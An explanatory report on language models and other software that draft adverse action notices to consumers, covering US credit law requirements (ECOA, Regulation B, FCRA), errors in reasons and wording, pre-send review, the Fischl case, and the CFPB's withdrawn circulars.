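# AI-drafted legal notices to consumers and the duty to review them

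## What these notices are and how software comes to write them

Lenders, insurers, debt collectors and public agencies send consumers letters that change the recipient's legal position. Such a letter can start a deadline, end a right or open a right of appeal. Sometimes the sender must send one before it can act, as lenders often must before repossessing a car or foreclosing on a house. Computers have filled in these letters for decades. More recently, software has also begun to choose which reasons to include and write the sentences.

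In US law, a letter denying someone credit is called an adverse action notice. It might read, "We cannot approve your request for a $9,000 car loan. Reason: length of employment." The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits credit discrimination, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the CFPB's official interpretation of that rule, says a creditor has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. The sample forms in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* give the applicant 60 days to request a free copy of the credit report behind the decision and, if the creditor left out the reasons, 60 days to ask for them.

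A default letter might read: "You are two payments behind. Pay $640 by 14 June, or we may demand the whole balance and take the car." The date matters most because the borrower can usually keep the loan in place by paying the overdue amount by then, but may lose that right afterwards. Whether the lender must send such a letter depends on the contract and the law that governs it.

A notice from a health insurer might read, "We will not pay for your scan of 3 March because it was not medically necessary. You may appeal within 180 days." *Your insurer's AI denied your claim in 1.2 seconds* (Komando, 2026), a consumer-advice column, gives the same 180-day limit. A patient who misses the deadline can lose the appeal even if the insurer's reason for refusing was weak.

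People act on the reasons in these letters as well as the dates. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) identifies two goals behind ECOA's requirement that creditors give reasons: applicants learn what to fix or dispute, and creditors who have to explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. A letter that gives the wrong reason defeats both goals.

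### Three steps, and an error at each

Producing a notice involves deciding the case, selecting the reasons and writing the text. A loan officer with a typewriter did all three more or less at once. An automated lender may use a different program for each step, and any one of them can go wrong while the other two work correctly.

Suppose Ellen Marsh wants that $9,000 car loan. Her lender uses a scorecard, which is a list of facts about an applicant with points for each answer. The points reflect how past customers with similar answers repaid. The lender adds up the points and approves anyone who reaches its pass mark of 95.

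| Item | Marsh's points | Average for applicants who only just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 33 | 32 |
| Time in current job | 30 | 30 |
| Card balances against card limits | 20 | 34 |
| Total | 83 | 96 |

Marsh fails. One method the CFPB accepts for finding the reason is to look for the item on which she scored furthest below the people who only just passed. That item is her card balances, so a correct notice would deny the loan and give a reason such as "card balances too high in relation to limits".

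Now suppose the nearly full card belongs to a different Ellen Marsh, and the credit bureau has mixed up the two files. With the right data she would have scored 34 on that item and 97 in all, and the lender would have approved her. The decision is wrong, but the notice has the same wording a correct denial would have produced. It is also faithful in the sense that it names the factor that drove the result, so comparing it with the scorecard would not reveal the error.

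A notice can also give the wrong reason for a correct denial. Suppose instead that the card really is Marsh's and the denial is right, but whoever set up the lender's software linked a low card score to the phrase "length of employment". Marsh waits a year, reapplies and is denied again. Software that works out reasons for groups of related inputs can make subtler errors of this kind. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives a credit card example in which knowing that the whole group hurt the applicant is not enough to tell whether the problem was heavy use of the limit, a high balance or a low limit. An applicant might pay down a high balance, but ask the card company to raise a low limit.

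Finally, the wording can be wrong even when the decision is right and the software has picked the right reason. The program that writes the letter might turn that reason into "because of late payments on your credit card", and Marsh would spend a month disputing late payments that nobody ever recorded. Or the letter might state the reason correctly but give her 30 days to request her free credit report when she has 60.

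### Before and after the letter goes out

A person can look for these errors in pre-send review, while the notice is still a draft, or in reconsideration, after the recipient complains or appeals. Reconsideration happens only if the recipient suspects that something is wrong, and the deadline in the letter is usually running by the time it starts.

Appeals and pre-send review catch different errors. Marsh is well placed to discover the stranger's card because she knows which cards she has and can order her credit report. A reviewer at the lender sees a complete file with a card near its limit and has no particular reason to doubt it. The reviewer is better placed to catch a wrong reason, because only the reviewer can open the scorecard. An appeals process, however generous, is therefore a poor substitute for pre-send review when the stated reason is wrong. Pre-send review will also miss many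 decision errors unless the reviewer checks the underlying records.

How much a reviewer can see also depends on how the lender built its system. Four set-ups cover most of the range, starting with the least automated.

### Set-up 1: a fixed template with reason codes

The oldest method uses no language model. A scorecard or other decision model (the software that scores or decides the case) rejects the applicant. A table then converts the items that scored worst into reason codes, which are standard phrases such as "length of employment", and a program inserts them into a fixed letter. One of the CFPB's sample forms has 23 such phrases to tick, plus a line for "other".

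Once this process is running, no step needs a person. Lendflow's *How to Send Adverse Action Notices Automatically* (2026), a vendor's guide for lenders, describes a workflow in which a declined application triggers the notice, software fills in the template with the reasons, and the system delivers and logs the notice.

It is best to check the template and the reason table before the software writes any letters. A lawyer can approve the template once, and a tester can run made-up applicants through the table to see which phrases come out. A mistake in the template repeats in every letter, which makes it serious but also fairly easy to find. Reading letters one at a time is less effective because a reviewer who sees only "length of employment" cannot tell whether that reason is right without the scoring points behind it. A more common problem is that the true reason may not be on the list,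 and choosing the nearest phrase does not satisfy Regulation B.

### Set-up 2: a language model turns feature attributions into prose

Many lenders now use decision models that combine their inputs in ways a list of points can't show. The usual way to explain such a model's score is feature attribution, which calculates each input's share of the score after the model has produced it. SHAP is the best-known method. For Marsh, the calculation might show that her card balances raised her estimated risk a lot, her time in the job raised it a little, and her income lowered it.

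The output is a table of positive and negative numbers, which is no use to most applicants, so the lender passes it to a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to produce likely next words. Given instructions and some material, it writes fluent prose. Quick, Colter and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Next Wave Arrives* that a language model can vary its answer, while a typical scoring model returns the same output for the same inputs. A reviewer's approval of one letter therefore does not cover the next, even when the inputs are the same.

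*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) contains a typical set of instructions. The drafting model receives the three inputs with the largest SHAP values, a one-sentence definition of a SHAP value, the predicted probability and the threshold for refusal. It also receives a profile of the person, including protected attributes such as sex or race, with a note that the prediction did not use them. The drafting model can therefore receive information about the person that was never given to the program that made the decision.

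Extra facts of this kind can end up in the text. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built this set-up from end to end and published one case in detail, in which an applicant with an income of $92,000 wanted to borrow $92,000. The size of the loan was by far the largest factor against the applicant, but the generated explanation never mentioned it. It instead listed age, income and the purpose of the loan as factors against the applicant, although all three lowered the risk according to the attributions. Age was in the applicant's profile but not among the four factors supplied as reasons. This is one case from a small model, so it cannot be used to estimate how often such errors occur, but it shows that a model can be given the right reasons and still leave them out.

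In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models a ranked list of factors and asked them to repeat it. In 3,000 attempts, the only error was one changed factor name, "past 2 months" instead of "past 2 years", which would be worth catching in a letter. Pratama and Tseng, whose findings seem to be the opposite, asked for sentences instead of lists, and a sentence has to state whether a factor helped or hurt.

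A reviewer who has the attribution table next to the draft can catch this sort of error, and much of the comparison can be automated. Pratama and Tseng propose checking automatically that the draft mentions only factors from the supplied list, gives the direction of each one correctly, and includes the largest. If a draft fails, the system sends a fixed template instead. That seems a sensible design, though it tests only the wording. A reviewer can't tell from the checks or the table whether the card belongs to someone else or whether the attribution misdescribes the decision model. The list is also incomplete. In their system, the top four factors accounted for 72.3% of the attribution on average, so the factors behind more than a quarter of it were not given to the drafting model as reasons.

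### Set-up 3: a language model reads the file and the rules

In the third arrangement, the language model receives the application, the decision and the rules, but no list of reasons, and has to work out why the application was denied. It selects the reasons and writes the text in a single step, so a reviewer has no separate record of the reasons to check the draft against.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives an example from US public housing. A family has assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a home it could live in. Either fact alone bars it from admission. A language model, Gemma-4-12B, wrote that the application failed because the assets exceeded the limit, and cited the correct regulation. The explanation was accurate, but the family could bring its assets under the limit, apply again and be denied because of the house. The explanation gave a real reason for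 the denial but did not offer recourse, which is a change that would reverse the decision.

Overlapping reasons are common in rules like these. In Arunkumar V's version of the housing rules, 2,204 of the 2,292 combinations of facts that lead to a denial involve at least two separate reasons. These are possible combinations, and real families will not be spread evenly across them. A reviewer can quickly confirm that the assets exceed $100,000, but noticing that the notice leaves out the house means going through every rule again, which is the work the software was meant to save.

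If a statistical model made the decision, there are no written rules for the language model to read, and it can only guess at the reasons. Geng and colleagues also tested this by giving language models the applicant's data and predicted risk, without the attributions, and asking for the four most important factors. Without worked examples, all three models averaged fewer than one match out of four. Picking four of the 24 available factors at random would have averaged about two-thirds of a match. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, but a model that writes better would still have no access to the calculation unless it was supplied.

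Nevada's unemployment agency goes further and has software propose the outcome of appeals, which it hears over Zoom. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), a Google system takes in the hearing transcript, compares it with similar cases and the law, and recommends a decision, which a human referee then verifies. The hearing reconsiders an earlier decision on benefits, while the referee's check is a review of the new ruling before the agency sends it.

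When The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* appeared in March 2026, the agency was about to start using the system. In tests on old appeals, the tool had sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to gather information from all the documents; the agency's director said staff had fixed both problems. The contract required state workers to judge the tool's decision correct nine times out of ten, which could leave referees to catch an error in one ruling in ten. Officials expected the tool to take five minutes and the review another 10 to 30, while a ruling without AI took anywhere from 10 minutes to several hours. In the simplest cases, a proper review therefore takes at least as long as writing the ruling without AI, which gives a busy referee a reason to skim. One state senator worried about this, saying, "You get used to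 it, and then you get comfortable with it." Researchers call the tendency automation bias.

### Set-up 4: an agent decides, writes and sends

An agent is software that works toward a goal through a series of steps, calling on other programs as needed, without waiting for a person between steps. For Marsh's loan, it would pull her credit file, decide, choose the reasons, draft the letter and send it, and it can do all this without an employee's sign-off. Quick and colleagues report that many financial firms began with a more cautious tool, a "copilot" that offers suggestions or rough drafts and leaves the final sign-off to an employee.

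Designers tend to leave the difficult cases to people. In *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting*, Richardson, Meyers and colleagues (2026) built an agent system for small-business insurance and tested it on invented applications. The system consults the insurer's guidebook, checks whether any decisive fact is missing, and then accepts the application, rejects it or refers it to a person. It did better overall than two simpler systems. It improved most on cases with missing information or several steps of reasoning, where the extra structure helped it avoid decisions unsupported by the evidence.

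That is encouraging for cases the agent can recognise as doubtful, but the human reviewer sees only the cases it refers. Staff can set the referral rules in advance and read a sample of letters afterwards, but checking letters that have already been posted is not pre-send review. Marsh's mixed-up credit file would probably never be referred, because no fact is missing from it and her score is well below the pass mark.

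## What US credit law requires a denial notice to say

Congress banned some kinds of credit discrimination in 1974 and added the duty to give reasons for denials in 1976. The statute, section 1691 of title 15 of the U.S. Code, covers notices in six short paragraphs. *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of the CFPB's Regulation B, gives more detail on deadlines and contents. The CFPB's official interpretation of the regulation has most of the detail on which reasons are good enough.

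Nearly all of this text covers the stated reason and the wording of the letter, and little of it limits the decision itself. Under ECOA, a lender that doesn't discriminate can refuse people because their cars are old, as long as it gives that as the reason.

### Which decisions require a notice

The statute defines adverse action as denying or revoking credit, changing the terms of an existing credit arrangement, or refusing to lend "in substantially the amount or on substantially the terms requested". Ellen Marsh, who wanted $9,000 for a car, should therefore get a notice if the lender refuses her outright, or if it offers $5,000 and she turns it down. If she takes the $5,000, the CFPB's definitions in Regulation B do not count the refusal to lend the full $9,000 as adverse action.

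For existing accounts, the notice requirement depends on whether the lender has singled anyone out. A card company that raises the rate on every account of a given class doesn't have to send ECOA notices, but one that closes only its accounts with low credit limits must notify each affected customer. Regulation B also excludes action on an account that is currently in default, so the default letter in the last section ("You are two payments behind") is not an adverse action notice, and other law governs it. The exclusion covers only current defaults. A lender that closes an account because the customer fell behind two years ago, but has since caught up, generally must send a notice.

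A lender can also deny credit without realising it. If a customer asks how mortgages work and an employee explains the lender's general policies, the customer hasn't applied for anything. But if the lender looks at the customer's own circumstances, decides it would refuse and tells the customer, it has denied an application, whatever the customer asked. In the CFPB's example, a lender tells someone that it wouldn't approve a mortgage because of a bankruptcy in their record. The examples involve loan officers, but a chatbot on a lender's website could presumably do the same thing, and nobody at the lender would know that it owed the customer a notice.

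### Deadlines

| What has happened | When the lender must notify the applicant |
|---|---|
| The lender has received a completed application | Within 30 days of receiving it |
| The lender has refused an incomplete application | Within 30 days of the refusal |
| The lender has taken adverse action on an existing account | Within 30 days of the action |
| The lender has made a counteroffer and the applicant hasn't accepted it | Within 90 days of making it |

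An application is complete once the lender has all the information it normally considers, including the credit report. The lender must collect this information with reasonable diligence, so it can't delay the deadline by not ordering the report. Mailing the letter counts as notifying the applicant. Consumer notices must be in writing, but a lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous calendar year may give them orally. The 30-day deadline leaves enough time for someone to review a letter before it goes out.

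A lender that can't decide on an application without missing information may refuse it as incomplete, or write to ask for the information and set a reasonable time limit. If the lender had enough information to decide and refused for some other reason, it can't give "incomplete application" as the reason. A language model drafting the notice could easily make this mistake when the file has a blank field, because the blank is real and easy to find.

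### What goes in the letter

The notice must state what the lender did, though it doesn't have to use the words "adverse action". It must also give the lender's name and address, name the federal agency that supervises the lender, and include a paragraph on the ban on discrimination. The regulation supplies the text of that paragraph and requires the lender's version to be "substantially similar". Having a drafting model rephrase it has no benefit and could introduce an error into an otherwise correct letter, such as dropping "marital status" from the list of prohibited grounds.

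The lender can either state its reasons in the letter or tell applicants that they have 60 days to ask for them. If it makes them ask, the letter must give the name, address and telephone number of the person or office to contact, and the lender must answer within 30 days of the request. It may answer by telephone, but must then tell applicants that they can have the reasons confirmed in writing.

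Giving reasons only on request puts applicants who don't ask at a disadvantage. If a stranger's card is in Marsh's file, a letter that mentions card balances gives her a clue to the error, but she gets no clue from a letter that offers reasons on request unless she asks for them. A lender nervous about machine-written reasons might still prefer to wait for requests. Some applicants will never ask, so staff would have fewer statements to check, and each would go to someone who had shown an interest in reading it.

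### Specific reasons

The statute requires "specific reasons", and Regulation B adds that they must be the "principal" ones. The regulation expressly bars a lender from saying only that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or policies, or that the applicant's score was too low. A lender can mention the score if it also gives the reasons. The CFPB's sample letter for scoring systems, for example, tells applicants that they didn't get enough points and then lists four factors, including type of occupation and number of recent credit inquiries.

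The reasons also have to be precise. Suppose a lender counts references from banks but not from finance companies. If an applicant has too few bank references, its denial letter must give the reason as "insufficient bank references". The broader phrase "insufficient credit references" could lead the applicant to collect finance company references that the lender won't count. If the right phrase isn't on the lender's checklist of reasons, the lender has to add it or write it on the line for "other".

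Regulation B doesn't require a specific number of reasons. In its interpretation of the rule, the CFPB says that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant, but it also forbids leaving out any principal reason. Regulation B doesn't define "principal" or set a threshold for it, so a lender with five factors of similar weight must decide whether the fifth is a principal reason.

The law doesn't require a lender to explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough, and the lender need not add that the residence was too short. This weakens the case for selling language models to lenders, since the models' main advantage is that they write full sentences. Full sentences also create more room for error. In the case that Pratama and Tseng published, the drafting model presented three factors as harmful when all three had helped the applicant. A lender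 using a bare list could still have named the wrong factors, but wouldn't have described their effect. A good explanation may well be more useful to the applicant than a three-word phrase, but it gives the lender no extra legal protection.

### Reasons that match the decision

Under the interpretation, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". In computer science terms, this requires a faithful explanation, which is how Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) read it in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. If a scoring system made the decision, the letter may give only factors that the system scored.

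A lender must disclose a factor that was an actual reason for the denial, even if the applicant may not see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The CFPB's example is "age of automobile". A drafting model could easily give low income as the reason instead, because it has learned from many texts in which lenders refuse people for low income or missed payments. A letter that cited income would also look more sensible to most readers, including a reviewer in a hurry.

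Many lenders combine a score with a person's judgement, and the reasons they give must come from the stage that the applicant failed. Suppose Marsh's score had just reached the pass mark and a loan officer had then refused her because her employer was about to close. The lender would have to give her employment as the reason, even though card balances were still her weakest item on the scorecard. If she had instead been sent to the loan officer because her score fell in a grey area between pass and fail, the lender would have to give reasons from both stages. Some lenders also refuse certain applicants automatically, for example after a bankruptcy, and they must name the factor that triggered the refusal. A drafting model that receives the whole file must therefore also be told at which stage the application failed.

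These requirements don't protect an applicant against bad data. A letter that gave Marsh's card balances as the reason for denial would comply with the rule even if the card near its limit belonged to someone else.

### Two lawful rankings from one scorecard

Marsh's lender compared her with applicants who had barely passed and looked for the item on which she fell furthest short. The CFPB also lets lenders compare an applicant with the average for all applicants in the same way.

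The two methods can give different results. In an invented example, Paul Reyes applies to a lender with a pass mark of 88 points, where more points are always better. "Card utilisation" is the share of a card's limit that the customer is using.

| Factor | Reyes's points | Average, barely passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 35 | 15 | 50 | 30 |
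| Card utilisation | 15 | 32 | 17 | 35 | 20 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 22 | 12 | 35 | 25 |
| Total | 45 | 89 | 44 | 120 | 75 |

Compared with the average for applicants who barely passed, Reyes did worst on card utilisation, then payment history, then length of history. Compared with the average for all applicants, he did worst on payment history, then length of history, then card utilisation. The CFPB accepts both rankings. A lender that gives only one reason can therefore lawfully cite either card utilisation or payment history as the principal reason, depending on which average it chose.

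The rankings differ because applicants as a whole outscored the people who barely passed by 15 points on payment history but by only 3 on card utilisation. Switching to the all-applicant average therefore adds 12 more points to everyone's shortfall on payment history than to their shortfall on utilisation. Compared with the people who barely passed, Reyes has a shortfall on utilisation that is only 2 points larger than his shortfall on payment history, so the switch reverses the order. The same would happen to any applicant at this lender whose shortfall on utilisation was larger by less than 12 points.

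The choice of method matters less as the letter lists more reasons. A letter listing all three factors would differ between the methods only in their order, and the interpretation has no rule about order. A letter listing two would pair payment history with card utilisation under one method and with length of history under the other. Real scorecards often have many more factors than a letter can usefully list, so disagreements like this one could be fairly common, depending on the lender's applicants.

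Shanklin and colleagues argue for comparing applicants with people near the pass mark. A denial letter explains why the lender refused someone instead of approving them, and it should show where they fell short of qualifying. That seems right for an applicant like Reyes, who has little use for a comparison with people who passed easily.

The CFPB also accepts any method whose results are substantially similar to those of either comparison. Shanklin and colleagues examine one candidate method, which researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for more complex models. It measures each factor's contribution against a reference profile of an approved applicant. The lender can choose a profile exactly at the pass mark, but the researchers' illustration uses a favourable one, at the 75th percentile on every input. Choosing a profile is even harder when the model's factors interact.

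Neither ranking shows Reyes how to get the loan. Matching the average card utilisation of people who barely passed would raise his total from 45 to 62. Also matching their payment history would take him to 77, still short of 88. He would pass only after fixing all three. A letter with two correctly chosen reasons would therefore leave out something he has to change, but it would still comply, because the law requires lenders to give reasons for a denial without having to explain how to get approved.

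A reviewer needs to know which method the lender uses, because someone who checks Reyes's letter against the wrong average could introduce an error into a correct letter. Even without knowing the method, a reviewer could question a two-reason letter that left out payment history, since it would match neither method and the lender would need some other justification for it.

### The separate credit report notice

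If any part of the decision rests on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires more disclosures (15 U.S.C. § 1681m). The lender must give the credit score it used, the key factors that lowered the score, and the name and contact details of the credit bureau. It must also tell the applicant that the bureau didn't make the decision and can't give the reasons for it, and that the applicant has the right to get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes in it. The FCRA duty also applies to insurance and employment decisions, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* explains.

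The key factors are easy to confuse with the principal reasons. Key factors explain the credit score, which may be only one of the things the lender looked at, while principal reasons explain the lender's decision. Suppose a lender refuses someone because of low income, and several recent credit inquiries have slightly lowered the person's credit score. "Number of recent inquiries" is a key factor, and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" is the principal reason. The CFPB states explicitly that a lender doesn't satisfy ECOA by listing the key factors or by telling applicants that it used a credit report.

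Lenders can put both sets of disclosures in one letter, as the CFPB's sample forms do. The letter may list up to four principal reasons and, further down, up to four key factors, or five if inquiries are among them. The two lists often contain similar phrases. If a drafting model merged them into one paragraph, the letter would be legally defective, even though it would be easier to read.

### Why Congress wanted reasons

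The main statement of why lenders must give reasons is a 1976 Senate report, quoted at length in *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), a Fifth Circuit appeals court decision about a vague reason for denying credit. The Senate committee wanted the requirement to discourage discrimination, show applicants what to improve, and let people correct mistakes when a lender had relied on bad information. The consumer office of the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare made a similar point about mistakes in a memo to the White House, now in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *HR6516 Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* (1976). People already had a right to learn what was in their credit files, and knowing why a lender had refused them would make that right more useful because they would know what to look for.

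It is less clear whether the letters achieve this. O'Shaughnessy cites an officer at one creditor who thought the duty made developers ask whether they were comfortable telling the world what their models relied on. Other analysts he cites think consumers can rarely act on the notices. Both views are opinions, and neither side offers a measurement. Shanklin and colleagues add that the deterrent works mainly against deliberate discrimination, and only if the letters give the actual reasons for denial. A lender that could give an innocent reason for a discriminatory denial would have little to fear from the requirement. A drafting model that tends to pick plausible reasons could hide discrimination in the same way without anyone intending it.

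### Fischl and the word "insufficient"

In September 1980 Terry Fischl tried to borrow $12,000 towards a $15,000 BMW. He was 27, owned his home and earned about $4,000 a month. The credit supervisor at General Motors Acceptance Corporation (GMAC) refused him because his credit history was short and he had never sustained monthly payments as large as the car loan would require. GMAC's system didn't count his mortgage. The denial letter gave one reason: "credit references are insufficient".

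The official checklist at the time included "insufficient credit references", and the trial court thought GMAC's wording was close enough. The Fifth Circuit reversed, reasoning that the checklist phrase suggested too few references, while GMAC's version suggested that something was wrong with the ones Fischl had. That distinction depends heavily on word order, and the court said only that the two phrases "arguably" differed. But it also held that the letter would fail even if they meant the same thing, because Fischl couldn't tell from it what to improve or correct. A GMAC employee had admitted at trial that the company's wording could cover many things.

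Fischl's credit report did contain errors. It listed one of his two current jobs as a past job and recorded a Sears account in good standing as only an inquiry. GMAC had marked the credit report section of its letter "disclosure inapplicable", so the letter gave him no way to find these mistakes. The trial court had excused the omission because the report contained nothing bad about him. The Fifth Circuit disagreed, since GMAC had relied on how little the report contained. GMAC staff gave Fischl fuller reasons when he telephoned, but the court held that this didn't make the letter adequate.

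The court faulted GMAC for the reason it stated and the disclosure it left out, but did not find that GMAC should have lent him the money. The part of the ruling about wording is probably the most useful for AI-drafted letters. A drafting model that rephrases reason codes to sound friendlier makes the kind of change GMAC made, and it may make a different one in each letter. Copying the official phrase exactly is safer only when the phrase fits the case.

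*Fischl* binds federal courts only in Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, and the checklist has since changed to include separate boxes for too few references and for the wrong type. The Justice Department had taken a similar view to the court's in 1979, when it obtained a consent judgment that stopped the retailer Montgomery Ward from using "insufficient credit references" without saying what was insufficient about them. Because Montgomery Ward agreed to it, the judgment is better evidence of what the government wanted than of what a court would have decided.

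### What a defective notice can cost

Under 15 U.S.C. § 1691e, a creditor that violates any ECOA requirement owes the applicant actual damages. According to the Fifth Circuit, these can cover humiliation and mental anguish as well as lost money. That mattered to Fischl because he had quickly found a cheaper loan elsewhere. The court sent the case back without deciding whether he should receive any damages.

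An applicant can also win up to $10,000 in punitive damages, plus attorney's fees, and generally has five years to sue. The Commerce Department complained in 1976 that the bill seemed to impose punitive damages even for a first, unintended mistake. The Fifth Circuit read the law more narrowly, limiting punitive damages to malicious, oppressive, reckless or similarly bad conduct. A lender that followed an official rule or interpretation in good faith has a defence, and Regulation B separately excuses some inadvertent errors.

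In a class action, punitive damages can't exceed $500,000 or 1% of the creditor's net worth, whichever is less. Congress set that cap in 1976 and hasn't changed it since. If a faulty reason table put the wrong reason in 100,000 letters, a class of all the recipients could win at most $5 each in punitive damages. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had wanted a limit of $50,000 or 1% of net worth, whichever was greater, which would have been $100 million for a bank worth $10 billion. Actual damages have no cap, but each person's loss from a misleading letter is often small and hard to prove. The cap therefore weakens the penalty most when a creditor repeats the same mistake many times, which is the kind of error software is most likely to make.

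The court also held that Fischl could seek damages under the FCRA, but that part of the decision is now out of date. In 2003 Congress added a paragraph to section 1681m that bars private lawsuits over violations of the section and leaves enforcement to government agencies and officials.

### Whether a person or a machine wrote it

The statute, the regulation and the interpretation set the same requirements whether a person or a machine wrote the letter. The creditor is responsible for the accuracy of the reasons, whether they come from a loan officer, a reason table or a language model. The CFPB withdrew its circulars on complex models in 2025, but its 2026 rule on discrimination left the notice requirements in place, as Shanklin and colleagues note.

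One comment in the interpretation does mention a person. It requires a lender that uses a "judgmental" system to give reasons that relate to what "the person making the decision" actually reviewed. Regulation B treats every system as judgmental unless it is a statistically validated scoring system, so a language model that reads files and refuses applicants could well count as judgmental even if no human makes the decision. The comment probably still applies in that case, because Regulation B defines "person" to include a corporation, so the person making the decision can be the lender itself.

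Regulation B protects a creditor when a third party sends a faulty notice, if the creditor gave the third party accurate information on time and had reasonable procedures to prevent violations. That protection appears in a paragraph about applications that a third party, such as a car dealer, submits to several creditors, so it may not cover a lender that bought a drafting model from a software company to write its own letters.

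## What the CFPB said about complex models and what still binds lenders

In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB published two circulars on how the notice rules apply to lenders that use complex decision models. A circular is a policy statement meant to help the agencies and state officials who enforce consumer finance law apply it consistently. The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, and in 2026 it changed Regulation B's rules on discrimination. Lenders still have to give specific and accurate reasons, but they have less official guidance on how to do it and less reason to expect the CFPB to check.

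### A model nobody can explain

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB said that a lender must give a rejected applicant specific reasons even when its model is too complex for the lender to identify them. ECOA has no exception for complex technology, and a lender that can't identify its reasons can't state them accurately, so the CFPB concluded that the law doesn't permit the lender to use such a model. The lender also couldn't defend itself by saying that it didn't understand the model.

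On this reading, the notice rules restrict how a lender makes decisions as well as what it writes afterwards. Suppose a lender has two models, and the one that predicts defaults slightly better is impossible to explain. The lender would have to use the other one, even if neither model discriminates.

The CFPB wrote in a one-sentence endnote that after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate a model. A lender that uses these methods has to be able to confirm that their results are accurate, and the CFPB warned that this might be impossible if the model is hard to interpret. These methods include feature attribution, which a lender would probably cite to show that it can explain its model.

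The endnote doesn't name an acceptable method or define validation. A lender using SHAP could show that the attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and a baseline, but SHAP ensures this by design, so it's weak evidence that the largest factor is the right one. A harder test would be to change that factor and see whether the decision changes. The CFPB also gave no acceptable error rate. If a method picks the wrong main factor for 2% of applicants, a lender that refuses 20,000 people will send 400 wrong letters, and it's unclear whether the CFPB would have considered that method validated.

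The circular is about the model that makes the decision. It doesn't mention language models that draft letters, but its reasoning seems to cover them, at least when the drafting model has to guess why a separate scoring model rejected an application. Neither circular asked lenders to review letters before sending them. A lender whose software reliably picked the right reasons could have met the standard without anyone reading the letters.

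### When the form doesn't list the real reason

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (September 2023) is about the checklist of reasons on the sample forms. Using the checklist protects a lender only if the phrase it ticks is specific and gives a principal reason for the decision. Regulation B already barred lenders from ticking the nearest phrase when the real reason wasn't listed. The circular's main contribution was to apply this rule to facts that people don't expect a lender to consider, such as data that companies collect by tracking consumers.

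In one of the CFPB's examples, a model refuses an applicant because of their profession. The lender might tick "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", on the theory that some professions have poor earning prospects. The CFPB thought this would likely break the law even if the lender believed the theory. An applicant who got that letter might add a second income to the next application, which wouldn't help if the refusal was based on their profession.

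The CFPB's other new example involves a card company that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where the customer shops. Giving "purchasing history" as the reason would be true, but the CFPB considered it too vague. The company would likely need to give details such as the type of shop, its location or the goods the customer bought. The CFPB cited a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the lender CompuCredit had limited credit lines partly because customers made purchases at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

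"Income insufficient" is the wrong reason in the first case, while "purchasing history" is the right reason but worded too broadly. A reviewer who reads only the letter could question the vague phrase but couldn't catch the wrong reason.

A fixed list of reasons can't cover every type of shop, so a lender would need a template such as "purchases at [type of shop]", which the software could complete as "purchases at pawn shops". If a drafting model softened that to "recent spending patterns", the letter would be too vague, as it would be if it said "purchasing history".

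The lender still wouldn't have to explain why pawn shops matter. The CFPB suggested that this makes it more important to name the factor precisely, because customers may not guess the connection. It also warned that disclosing a factor accurately doesn't make it lawful to use, for example if using someone's shopping habits amounts to illegal discrimination.

### The withdrawal in May 2025

The CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with many other guidance documents, on 12 May 2025 in a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal. It gave three reasons. First, it now wanted to issue guidance only where that was necessary and would reduce compliance costs, and it didn't want the old documents used while staff reviewed them. Second, it was cutting its enforcement to what the law requires, partly because other federal and state agencies do much of the same work,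 so it needed less guidance. Third, it argued that nobody had a strong claim to keep relying on documents that were never binding.

The notice describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". While the review continues, CFPB staff are not to enforce the documents or rely on them, so a lender that departs from the circulars faces less risk from the CFPB. The CFPB also complained that its past guidance had often gone beyond what the statutes say. A lender could quote that complaint in court, although the CFPB didn't direct it at either circular.

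The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), an advocacy group that advises consumers' lawyers, counts 67 withdrawn documents. It argues that withdrawal did not weaken their reasoning, because the statutes, regulations and official interpretations had not changed. The Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright* (2024) that courts must find the best reading of a statute for themselves, and judges can still adopt a circular's analysis if they find it convincing. In 2017 the Supreme Court cited an FTC commentary on credit reporting that had lost its official status six years earlier. NCLC adds that a future CFPB director could restore the documents as easily as the current one withdrew them.

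In a footnote to the notice, the CFPB criticised a 2023 opinion on the fees that large banks charge for account information, so NCLC overstates when it writes that the CFPB didn't criticise any specific interpretation. But the notice has no similar criticism of the circulars, and NCLC's broader argument seems right. The CFPB wrote in the 2023 circular that circulars impose no legal requirements on outside parties, so withdrawing one can't have removed a requirement. The CFPB and NCLC can both be correct, because the CFPB was telling its own staff what to enforce, while NCLC was predicting what a court might accept.

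### The 2026 rule and the effects test

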